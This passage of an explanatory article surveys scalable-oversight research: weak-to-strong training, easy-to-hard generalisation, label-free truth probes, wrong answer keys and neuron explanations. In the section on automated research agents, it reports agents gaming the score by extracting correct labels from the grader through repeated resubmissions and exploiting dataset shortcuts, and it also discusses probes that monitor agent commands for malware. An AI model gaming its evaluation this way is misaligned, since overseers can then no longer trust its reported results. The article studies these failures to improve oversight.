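| Large model, trained on correct answers | 81.2% |

By the formula above, the PGR is 31.6/38.1, or 0.83. But training on the small model's answers raised the large model's accuracy by less than one point. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained large model, which gives a recovery of 12%.

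The same problem appears in the 2023 experiment. On chess puzzles, some student models trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than they had before that training. On many of the language benchmarks, showing the largest models five correctly answered examples worked about as well as training them on correct labels, so the models already had the knowledge and it was fairly easy to bring out.

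The positive results still matter, because many alignment proposals depend on getting a model to use what it has learned. But a high PGR alone doesn't show that the weak labels brought out that knowledge.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues found that students did much better on the language benchmarks if the training let them disagree with their supervisors. They added what they call an auxiliary confidence loss, which replaces each label with a mixture:

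target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's current answer.

The student's current answer counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30%, but the student leans towards yes. If the weight α on the student's own answer is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student towards 0.3, but this target lets it keep answering yes. α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns mostly from the supervisor's labels at first.

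A student could learn to answer "yes" to everything and grow more confident in doing so. To prevent this, the method sets the cut-off between yes and no so that half the answers in each batch count as yes. This suits benchmarks with equal numbers of yes and no answers, but is harder to apply to open-ended answers.

The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It slightly lowered the scores of small students, which had less knowledge of their own to rely on.

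The gains don't carry over to every task, even with a large student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on labels from GPT-2. The confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61% on science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, so the student was less accurate than GPT-2. With a better supervisor, the same loss raised PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%.

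Lang, Huang and Li got better results by first training the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. When the predicted probability was above 80%, they trained the student on its own answer. Otherwise they used the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as supervisor, PGR rose to 65% on the science questions and 15% on BoolQ.

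Uzunoğlu and colleagues filter the supervisor's labels instead. They train a small network to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers is right from the supervisor's internal activity, then keep only the answers this network rates most likely to be correct. In the example with 13 billion weights, this raised the student's accuracy from 74.7% to 80.9%, almost the same as the accuracy from training on correct answers.

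Both methods need some correct labels, though not for the questions the student is learning to answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their filter on one multiple-choice benchmark and used it on others. It worked less well when they changed the format, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. People who wanted to use such a filter on questions they couldn't check would have to train it on questions they could check, and the two sets might differ in more than format.

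Other methods helped with particular tasks. Burns and colleagues trained a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labelled its data. This improved the results for the largest students on chess, but it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on ChatGPT replies. On the replies, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which reply people preferred.

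### When students copy mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that the students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the two must have shared some wrong answers. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong.

Larger students copied fewer of the weaker model's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

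Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language benchmarks and 5 points on ChatGPT replies, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

To learn which mistakes students copy, the researchers built supervisors with known kinds of error. They took a model's internal representation of each science question, which is a long list of numbers. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only the first part of the list, while the student used all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them.

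They then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. Finally, they combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the flips. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as averaging many human reports does.

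In another test, the researchers made the supervisor's answer easy to copy by adding a sentence to each question that stated the supervisor's opinion, correct or incorrect, and then asking what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

### How people differ from weak models

This last test matters because people's mistakes may be much easier to copy than a small model's. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them a lot of training in predicting what people will think but little in predicting a particular small model's errors. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting human judgements, which would make the human simulator a more serious problem than it was in their experiment.

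They also point out that the students may have seen many of the answers in pretraining. For example, web pages contain plenty of simple science questions with people's answers. Knowledge that no person has would not appear there in the same way and may be harder to bring out.

As a partial check, they tested image models called DINO, which had learned from pictures without category labels. AlexNet, a much older network, labelled 40,000 photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A classifier trained on those labels, using the larger DINO model's representation, reached 64.2%. With correct labels it reached 74.9%, so the PGR was about 0.42. This shows that students can beat their supervisors without having seen the answers in pretraining. However, the categories were ordinary objects and animals that people can recognize, so the experiment didn't test knowledge that people lack.

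The experiments also leave out the last stage of RLHF. Burns and colleagues measured how often their reward models picked the better of two existing replies, but they didn't train another model to score highly on those reward models. They therefore didn't test how well the reward models would withstand overoptimisation.

### Why students can beat their teachers

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a student wouldn't simply reproduce its supervisor, usually called the teacher in this literature. One is that copying some mistakes would force the student to make others. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives the example of a crude rule that labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves all other reviews unlabelled.

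A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by checking for the same two words, but it then repeats every mistake and has no basis for labelling other reviews. A student that starts from a pretrained representation of whole texts does better. It might place "an incredible waste of two hours" near many negative reviews that the rule labels correctly. To copy the rule's mistake on this review, it would have to label the review differently from its neighbours or mislabel them too.

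Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn this into a bound on the student's error. The bound applies if wrongly labelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours and the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. Their theory predicts that the student will correct isolated mistakes, including systematic ones, as long as it represents the mislabelled cases as similar to ones the teacher gets right. If the teacher mislabels a whole group of similar cases, such as all sarcastic reviews, those cases may have no correctly labelled neighbours from which the student could learn the right answer.

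*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents the related idea that the weak labels bring out features the strong model learned earlier. If so, the labels only need to be good enough to pick out the right feature, not to teach it. But if a feature representing what a person would say fits the labels better than one representing the truth, the same process could pick out the wrong feature.

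A second explanation is **regularisation**, which discourages the student from fitting every detail of the labels, for example by penalising large weights. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student with suitable regularisation can make up for a teacher that had too little. The teacher has fitted some of the noise in its own training data, and the student's penalty filters out part of it. Regularisation would probably not remove a simple mistake that runs through the whole dataset, because such a mistake is easy to fit.

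**Early stopping.** A student may also learn the useful pattern before it learns the teacher's mistakes. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study this in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, using simulated data that resemble photographs of dogs, with faces that are easy to recognise and tails that are hard. The teacher can recognise only faces, so its labels are mostly right on pictures that show both, and the student can learn from those pictures what tails look like. When a picture shows only a tail, the teacher's labels are no better than guesses.

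With enough data, the student first learns both faces and tails, and its error on new pictures falls almost to zero, even though it still disagrees with many of the teacher's labels. If training continues until it fits all of them, it memorises the wrong guesses and its error returns to about the teacher's level. This matches the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues saw. It also suggests that early stopping works only for mistakes that take longer to learn than the truth. In one test, Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, and students learned that pattern very quickly.

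In simple cases, the student can have much less error than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks in which only the last layer learns, and derives conditions under which the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. The gain can shrink or vanish if training stops at a different time or the target is more complicated.

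**Limited labels.** The explanations so far give the student some advantage, such as a better representation or a shorter training run. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that the student can outperform the teacher without one. In the paper's simplest case, both are the same kind of linear model, trained without regularisation until they fit their data exactly. The student can still outperform the teacher if it sees the right number of teacher-labelled examples.

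Suppose the model has 1,000 weights. With 1,000 independent examples, the student recovers all the teacher's weights and so copies its mistakes too. With fewer examples, it recovers only part of the teacher. If the lost part contains more error than useful information, the student does better than the teacher. With too few examples, the student usually loses too much useful information to do better. The range of examples that works depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary, and it can split into two separate ranges.

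If the student has more features than the teacher, the limit can come from either the number of labels or the size of the student. When labels are the scarcer of the two, adding more eventually removes the benefit. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite tests on language models with the same result. So collecting more labels, the usual remedy for a network that makes mistakes, can make a student worse if the labels come from a flawed source.

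### Choosing a supervisor

A more accurate supervisor isn't always a better one to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a supervisor's value to the student depends on the part of its error that the student learns. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

One way to get these figures is to split the supervisor's error into two parts, of size 4 and 1, and suppose the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can't represent the larger part, it inherits only the smaller one, and its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. A supervisor with a big mistake that the student can't learn may therefore be more useful than one with a small mistake that the student can learn.

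This is a problem for human supervision if language models can easily represent people's mistakes. It also means developers can't choose between supervisors by accuracy alone.

Developers also cannot always choose by comparing the supervisors' answers. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true answers differ. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A developer cannot tell which situation they are in, however much unlabelled data they have.

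A few correct labels can settle the question, because the developer needs to learn only how the truth relates to a small number of differences between the students, at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. But where people can't check the answers, even a few correct labels may be unavailable. The results cover only squared error and students that learn in a linear way, and all the experiments use synthetic data, so nobody knows how often accuracy is misleading in practice.

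### Claude agents search for better methods

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, each given a vague starting point such as reweighting the data. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

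The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion weights, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined new examples from these collections with examples from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, so a method also had to work on data from unfamiliar sources.

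In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Without separate starting points, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

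One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as an unreliable witness:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. Its answers give an initial probability for each reply.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. The estimate depends on how confident the supervisor is, how consistent the strong model is, and whether the two agree.
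3. Combine the supervisor's label with the initial probability using Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat the process.

For example, suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor prefers B. On examples like this, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then

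(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70.

The student trains on a label that favours A, although the supervisor chose B. The method needs no correct labels, but it relies on the strong model's own predictions being useful. If the strong model and the supervisor make the same mistake, combining their answers makes the student more confident in it.

Another method, which reached 0.93, used contrast-consistent search to find a direction in the strong model's internal activity that might correspond to the truth. It gave more weight to examples where this direction agreed with the supervisor, then adjusted the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies were swapped.

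### Transfer and shortcuts

The researchers tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and code, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code.

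This is better evidence than the score of 0.97 on chat replies, because there the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they were effectively tuning their methods on the test. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one.

They also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

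- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and chose that answer.
- On code, agents grouped solutions by which model had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones.
- Some agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.
- Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system. They changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and checked whether the PGR went up or down.

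None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them, but agents found new tricks after the researchers patched the environment. Tests on unfamiliar data didn't reliably expose the tricks. On mathematics and code, methods that exploited patterns in the dataset also did well on the harder test questions, because those questions contained the same patterns.

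Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The method had produced a large gain on small models, but here the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only asked it to choose A or B without reasoning first.

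The agents' progress also depended on a score that would be unavailable where people can't check the answers. The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces but used those labels to calculate every PGR the agents received. Burns and colleagues also looked at correct labels many times while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks for a final test.

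Wen, Qiu and colleagues hope a method that works on many checkable tasks could later train models to judge tasks with no clear score. Developers would have to choose that method by its results on checkable tasks, where a trick such as picking the most common answer can look like a real improvement.

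## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

A weaker model can label hard questions, but its labels are often wrong. Developers can instead train a model only on questions that people answer reliably, then use it on harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. Christiano and colleagues considered the same strategy for the SmartVault, where people would label only the scenes they understood.

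As with weak labels, researchers hope that a pretrained model already represents the answers to hard questions, so training on a few easy examples may be enough to make it give those answers.

### Encouraging results in 2024

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the idea on school and university science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. They sorted the questions by measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They then compared three versions of a model on the hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no extra training. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

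SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained).

Each term is an accuracy on hard questions. If the untrained model gets 50% right, training on hard questions gives 60% and training on easy ones gives 58%, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. Like the measure that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used in place of PGR, SGR uses the model's performance without the training as its baseline.

For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the training consisted of eight or ten examples in the prompt. Training on easy questions sometimes worked better than training on hard ones, because people label easy questions more accurately. In one test on science questions, it did so when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

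The SGR fell as the gap in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On university science questions, it was 74% after training on questions for 13-year-olds and 57% after training on questions for 8-year-olds. Hase and colleagues needed correct answers to score the models, so they couldn't include questions that nobody can answer. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

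In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained models on solutions to levels 1–3 and tested them on all five. A model with 34 billion weights scored 32.2%, compared with 35.4% when trained on all five levels.

Their main idea was that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a network that judges solutions might handle harder problems better than a network that writes solutions. They trained reward models on easy problems to judge solutions and their individual steps, then used these models to score solutions to hard problems. The 34-billion-weight model reached 52.5% when a reward model ranked 1,024 attempts at each problem. A model with 7 billion weights reached 34.0% after reinforcement learning with such a reward model. Training with human labels on levels 1–3 alone could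 beat ordinary training on all five levels.

### Wider gaps in difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues later measured difficulty more finely in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), estimating it from the answers that thousands of language models had given to six sets of questions. They assumed that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability σ(θ − β), the same curve the Bradley–Terry model uses, and chose the values of θ and β that best fitted the answers. They then split each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on each group, and tested it on the others.

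Training on one group of questions helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model ended up less accurate than before training. On one broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group improved on the next-easiest groups but did poorly on the harder half.

Kordi and colleagues think the 2024 studies were too optimistic because they relied on human measures of difficulty, which had little relation to which questions were hard for models. A "hard" test set could therefore contain many questions that were easy for a model. The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict a model's accuracy. For supervision, though, difficulty for people is the more relevant measure, because supervision depends on which questions people can check. Questions that are hard for people but easy for models are the favourable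 case for training on easy questions, but the newer results suggest it may fail on questions that are hard for both.

The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues trained models only to reproduce correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that when models were trained on small planning problems, every method tested except this one improved their results on larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning worked best. So the decline Kordi and colleagues found across difficulty levels may be partly due to their training method.

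### Looking for the truth without labels

Another approach, unsupervised elicitation, uses no labels. Researchers look inside a pretrained model for something that behaves like the truth of a statement. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested both these methods and easy-to-hard training in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), using data with problems that real applications are likely to have.

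Many of the methods use a linear probe. The researchers give the model each claim twice, once followed by "True" and once by "False", and record its internal activity at the last word. Each recording is a long list of numbers, φ⁺ for the first version and φ⁻ for the second. The researchers subtract the average of all the "True" recordings from each φ⁺, and the average of all the "False" recordings from each φ⁻, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe is a list of weights, w, and the claim's truth score is

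w·φ⁺ − w·φ⁻,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

Ordinary training can find w when labels are available. Canavan and colleagues trained their easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it on much harder tasks.

Contrast-consistent search finds w without labels. It converts the two activities into probabilities, p⁺ that the claim is true and p⁻ that it is false, and minimises

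[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term prevents a probe from getting a perfect score by answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

This formula has no term for truth, so any feature that applies to exactly one version of each claim can give a low loss. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ everywhere also leaves the loss unchanged, so we can't tell from the loss which end of the scale means "true". Canavan and colleagues chose the end that agreed better with the correct answers, which gave the label-free methods some help that developers might not have in practice.

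The researchers also tried using the direction in which the differences between φ⁺ and φ⁻ varied most. In another method, called bootstrapping, they prompted the model to label some claims without using a probe, put those labels into its prompt as examples, and had it label the claims again. They repeated this over several rounds.

### A feature more conspicuous than truth

Canavan and colleagues first tested what happens when the data contain a feature that the model represents more prominently than truth. They used grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. To each problem they added a sentence saying that a professor had given a particular answer, which they picked at random from the two solutions, so the professor's opinion was no evidence of which solution was correct.

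The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead changed the punctuation of one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed the tense, most stayed within 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more conspicuous to the model.

Burns and colleagues had also found that students copy an opinion stated in the question, but the training labels in their experiment matched that opinion. Here no label rewarded agreement with the professor. A feature that tracks whether the professor agrees with a claim can satisfy the consistency loss, because a professor who agrees with a claim disagrees with its negation. A feature that tracks what a person would believe can satisfy it for the same reason, so a label-free method could learn a human simulator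 without being trained on human reports.

The methods did worse on natural data. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for factual accuracy, and the researchers added a question about whether each statement was left-wing. The two properties were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers mostly matched it. But when the prompt was about factual accuracy, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning more closely. In a collection of online comments, most methods' answers matched how toxic a comment was at least as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

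### When nearly all the examples are alike

Developers often don't know how many of their unlabelled examples are true. If they want to detect malicious code, for example, nearly all their examples may be harmless. Such an imbalance could be a particular problem for probes that subtract averages. If every claim in the training data is false, every "True" version is wrong and every "False" version is right. The difference between the averages of the two versions then includes the difference between right and wrong, which subtracting the averages should remove.

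On mathematics problems, the results only partly matched this reasoning. When all the training solutions were correct, two of the label-free probes did much worse than with balanced data. But when all the solutions were incorrect, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run on a computer. Some sequences were safe, while others downloaded and ran a stand-in for malware. The researchers measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used those training sequences scored above 0.75.

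The easy-to-hard probe didn't use these sequences, so the imbalance couldn't affect it. With Llama 3.1 70B it scored 0.87, even though it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B it scored 0.67, while a label-free probe on the same model reached 0.75 when the data were balanced. Training on an easy dataset can therefore avoid the imbalance, but how well this works depends on the model.

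The command data had another problem even when balanced. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), attributes the low scores partly to conspicuous features such as length. A real collection of agent records could easily have both problems at once.

### Questions with no available answer

Some questions have no objective answer, and others are too hard for the model. A good method would score both kinds in the middle of its scale. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political claims, such as a statement about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. They wanted correct solutions to score high, incorrect ones to score low, and political claims to fall in between.

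They measured the share of the variation in scores that came from within the mathematics problems. With M for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones, the share is

½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of M − mean of P)²].

The share is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same average and the same spread, and 91% if the averages match but the variance of the political scores is a tenth of that of the mathematics scores. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method got less than 60%, including some that ranked correct mathematics solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. When the averages are equal, a share below 60% means that the standard deviation of the political scores is at least 80% of that of the mathematics scores.

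The methods failed in different ways. Contrast-consistent search separated mathematics from politics, so its score mostly indicated a claim's subject. Bootstrapping could tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it also came to label all politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers acknowledge that mixing such different subjects is unrealistic and probably made the first kind of failure more likely.

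### Two attempts at a remedy

Even if the most prominent feature is the wrong one, truth might be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore tried ensembles of 128 or 256 probes. In one version, each probe got a positive weight if it agreed with the earlier probes on more than half of the examples, and a negative weight otherwise. In another, probes that did better on the easy dataset got much more weight. A probe that ranked easy statements correctly 80% of the time counted about 20 times as much as one that did no better than chance.

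They also trained single probes on both the consistency loss for the hard questions and the labels for the easy ones. The unlabelled questions could show which features matter in the hard data, and the easy labels could rule out features unrelated to truth.

Both ideas helped in some cases. Some ensembles followed factual accuracy on the political statements where other methods followed political leaning, but they didn't avoid the toxicity feature in the online comments. No technique did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

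One likely reason is that easy labels can rule out a feature only if, in the easy data, it varies and sometimes fails to match the truth. Statements about the sizes of numbers have no political leaning, so a probe that responds to both truth and politics could fit them perfectly. Adding easy political statements would help rule out the political feature, but developers would have to know in advance that it mattered.

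Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models from 2024, which had to judge each claim without reasoning first. They didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, or the weak-to-strong methods. Their results show that the methods they did test are fragile, but stronger models may do better.

### Why these failures can stay silent

Developers can measure an elicitation method's accuracy on grade-school mathematics because they have the answers, but they need the method for questions such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. If the method follows the wrong feature on those questions, its scores can look as confident as before, and there are no labels to reveal the mistake. Canavan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure could go unnoticed until it becomes catastrophic.

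They recommend testing new methods on data that contain the expected problems. This is better than relying on standard benchmarks, but they acknowledge that a method could pass every such test and still fail because of a problem nobody expected.

Developers can sometimes estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the full answer to any question. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that need several kinds of expertise. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but able to rule out heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is correct.

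Suppose the specialist rules the option out. A system that answers correctly never chooses that option, while a system that answers wrongly chooses it with probability 1/(K − 1). If the system avoids the excluded options in a share q of cases, its accuracy is therefore

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q = 90%, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. These partial labels carry less information than full answers, so in this example an equally precise estimate requires almost four times as many.

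The method reveals some failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, it needs a specialist who can reliably judge each option, and it doesn't help if the specialists are wrong about their own field or if nobody can rule out any of the options.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these experiments treat the answer key as correct, but on the hardest questions the key can be less reliable than the model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from experts in many areas. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that could search the web and run code, got 49 right at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

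The model's score was lower at first. The researchers then examined several answers they had marked wrong, consulted the experts, and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in each of these cases. A model trained on the original answer key would have lost reward for giving correct physics answers.

People found the errors because a disagreement prompted them to look again. They could then check the calculation step by step, which is easier than noticing an error with no hint that it exists. But looking again only when the model's answer differs from the answer key can't reveal a mistake that both share.

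Wrong answer keys are common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine 308 cases from six benchmarks in which a model appeared to fail. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to faulty grading and 19 to the model. In one case, an automatic grader rejected P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the key gave √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

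On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review. Part of the rise came from removing flawed questions, which reduced the set from 202 to 116, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

Wrong answer keys also complicate research on easy-to-hard generalisation. If the key to a question is wrong, every competent model appears to fail it, and a method that estimates difficulty from models' answers will classify it as very hard. Some of the poor results on the hardest groups of questions could therefore come from wrong keys. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in the experiments by Kordi and colleagues.

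### Tests that don't need a human judge

In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the human judge. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean. The checker, a program, then tests whether each step follows from earlier steps and the axioms by fixed rules. It applies the same rules to every proof, whatever its length, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the writing is or how tired a reader gets.

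AI systems already use such checks on results at the edge of human knowledge. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which was released with a formal proof in September 2026. They also cite the "dying percolation conjecture", a problem about random networks that AI agents solved and that has a formal proof in Lean.

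People still have to confirm that the formal theorem expresses the question they meant to ask. A wrong definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the checker will accept a valid proof of the easy one. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so they take far less work to check.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatic checks exist for mathematical answers, code, formal proofs and games. Creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents usually have no exact test. The automatic checks also vary in how much work they leave to people.

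| Task | Automatic test | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a formal theorem | A proof checker | Whether the theorem expresses the intended question |
| Calculating a known result | Comparison with the key | Whether the key is right |
| Writing a program | Running it on test cases | Whether the tests cover what matters |
| Writing an essay or giving advice | None | The whole answer |

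Research includes tasks from both ends of this table. A physicist has to choose a worthwhile problem before anyone can check a calculation. Chandra and colleagues think that current agents lack taste in choosing problems and, when asked for new ones, focus on details that a person might find uninteresting. They base this view on their own experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify it.

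## Networks trained to explain other networks

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside neural networks. A large model has far more parts than people could examine, so researchers would like other networks to do some of the work. One proposal is to have people inspect parts of a network and write explanations of them, then train a second network to produce similar explanations. The thermometer argument was a criticism of this plan. The alternative is to train the second network on questions that experiments can settle, such as what the first network does after someone changes one of its parts.

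### Neurons and their explanations

A language model processes text in layers made up of small units called neurons. For each token, a neuron combines the numbers it receives into a single number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron fires on a token if its activation there is above zero. They also use "activations" for the long list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

The usual way to explain a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the neuron fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading, because the pattern it finds can depend on which text is used. Among questions from the website Quora, one neuron in Google's language model BERT fired most strongly on those about what songs mean. In Wikipedia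 passages, it fired most strongly on sentences that began with dates and described events, and in novels, on sentences about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

The neurons in the study had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text, so this one wasn't unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, and about as often (82%) in the sets for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. For sentences picked at random, the figure was 14%.

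A researcher who saw only the Quora sentences would explain the neuron as a detector of questions about songs. Colleagues who saw the same sentences would probably agree, and a network trained on their explanations would learn to give the same explanation. Its imitation error would be tiny, and collecting more explanations based on the Quora sentences would not reveal the report error.

### Matching a person or predicting a result

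Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but a researcher who has seen a few passages about the turn of the millennium explains it as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". A second network that gives the same explanation gets full marks if it is scored on matching the researcher, but does worse if it is scored on predicting when the neuron fires. This example is adapted from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

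| Text contains | Prediction from the explanation | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|
| "2000" | Fires | Fires |
| "2001" | Fires | Doesn't fire |
| "pizza" | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

If passages with "2000" and "2001" are equally common in the test, the neuron fires on only half the passages that fit the explanation. Training the second network to predict when the neuron fires would push it to leave out 2001, whatever the researcher had written.

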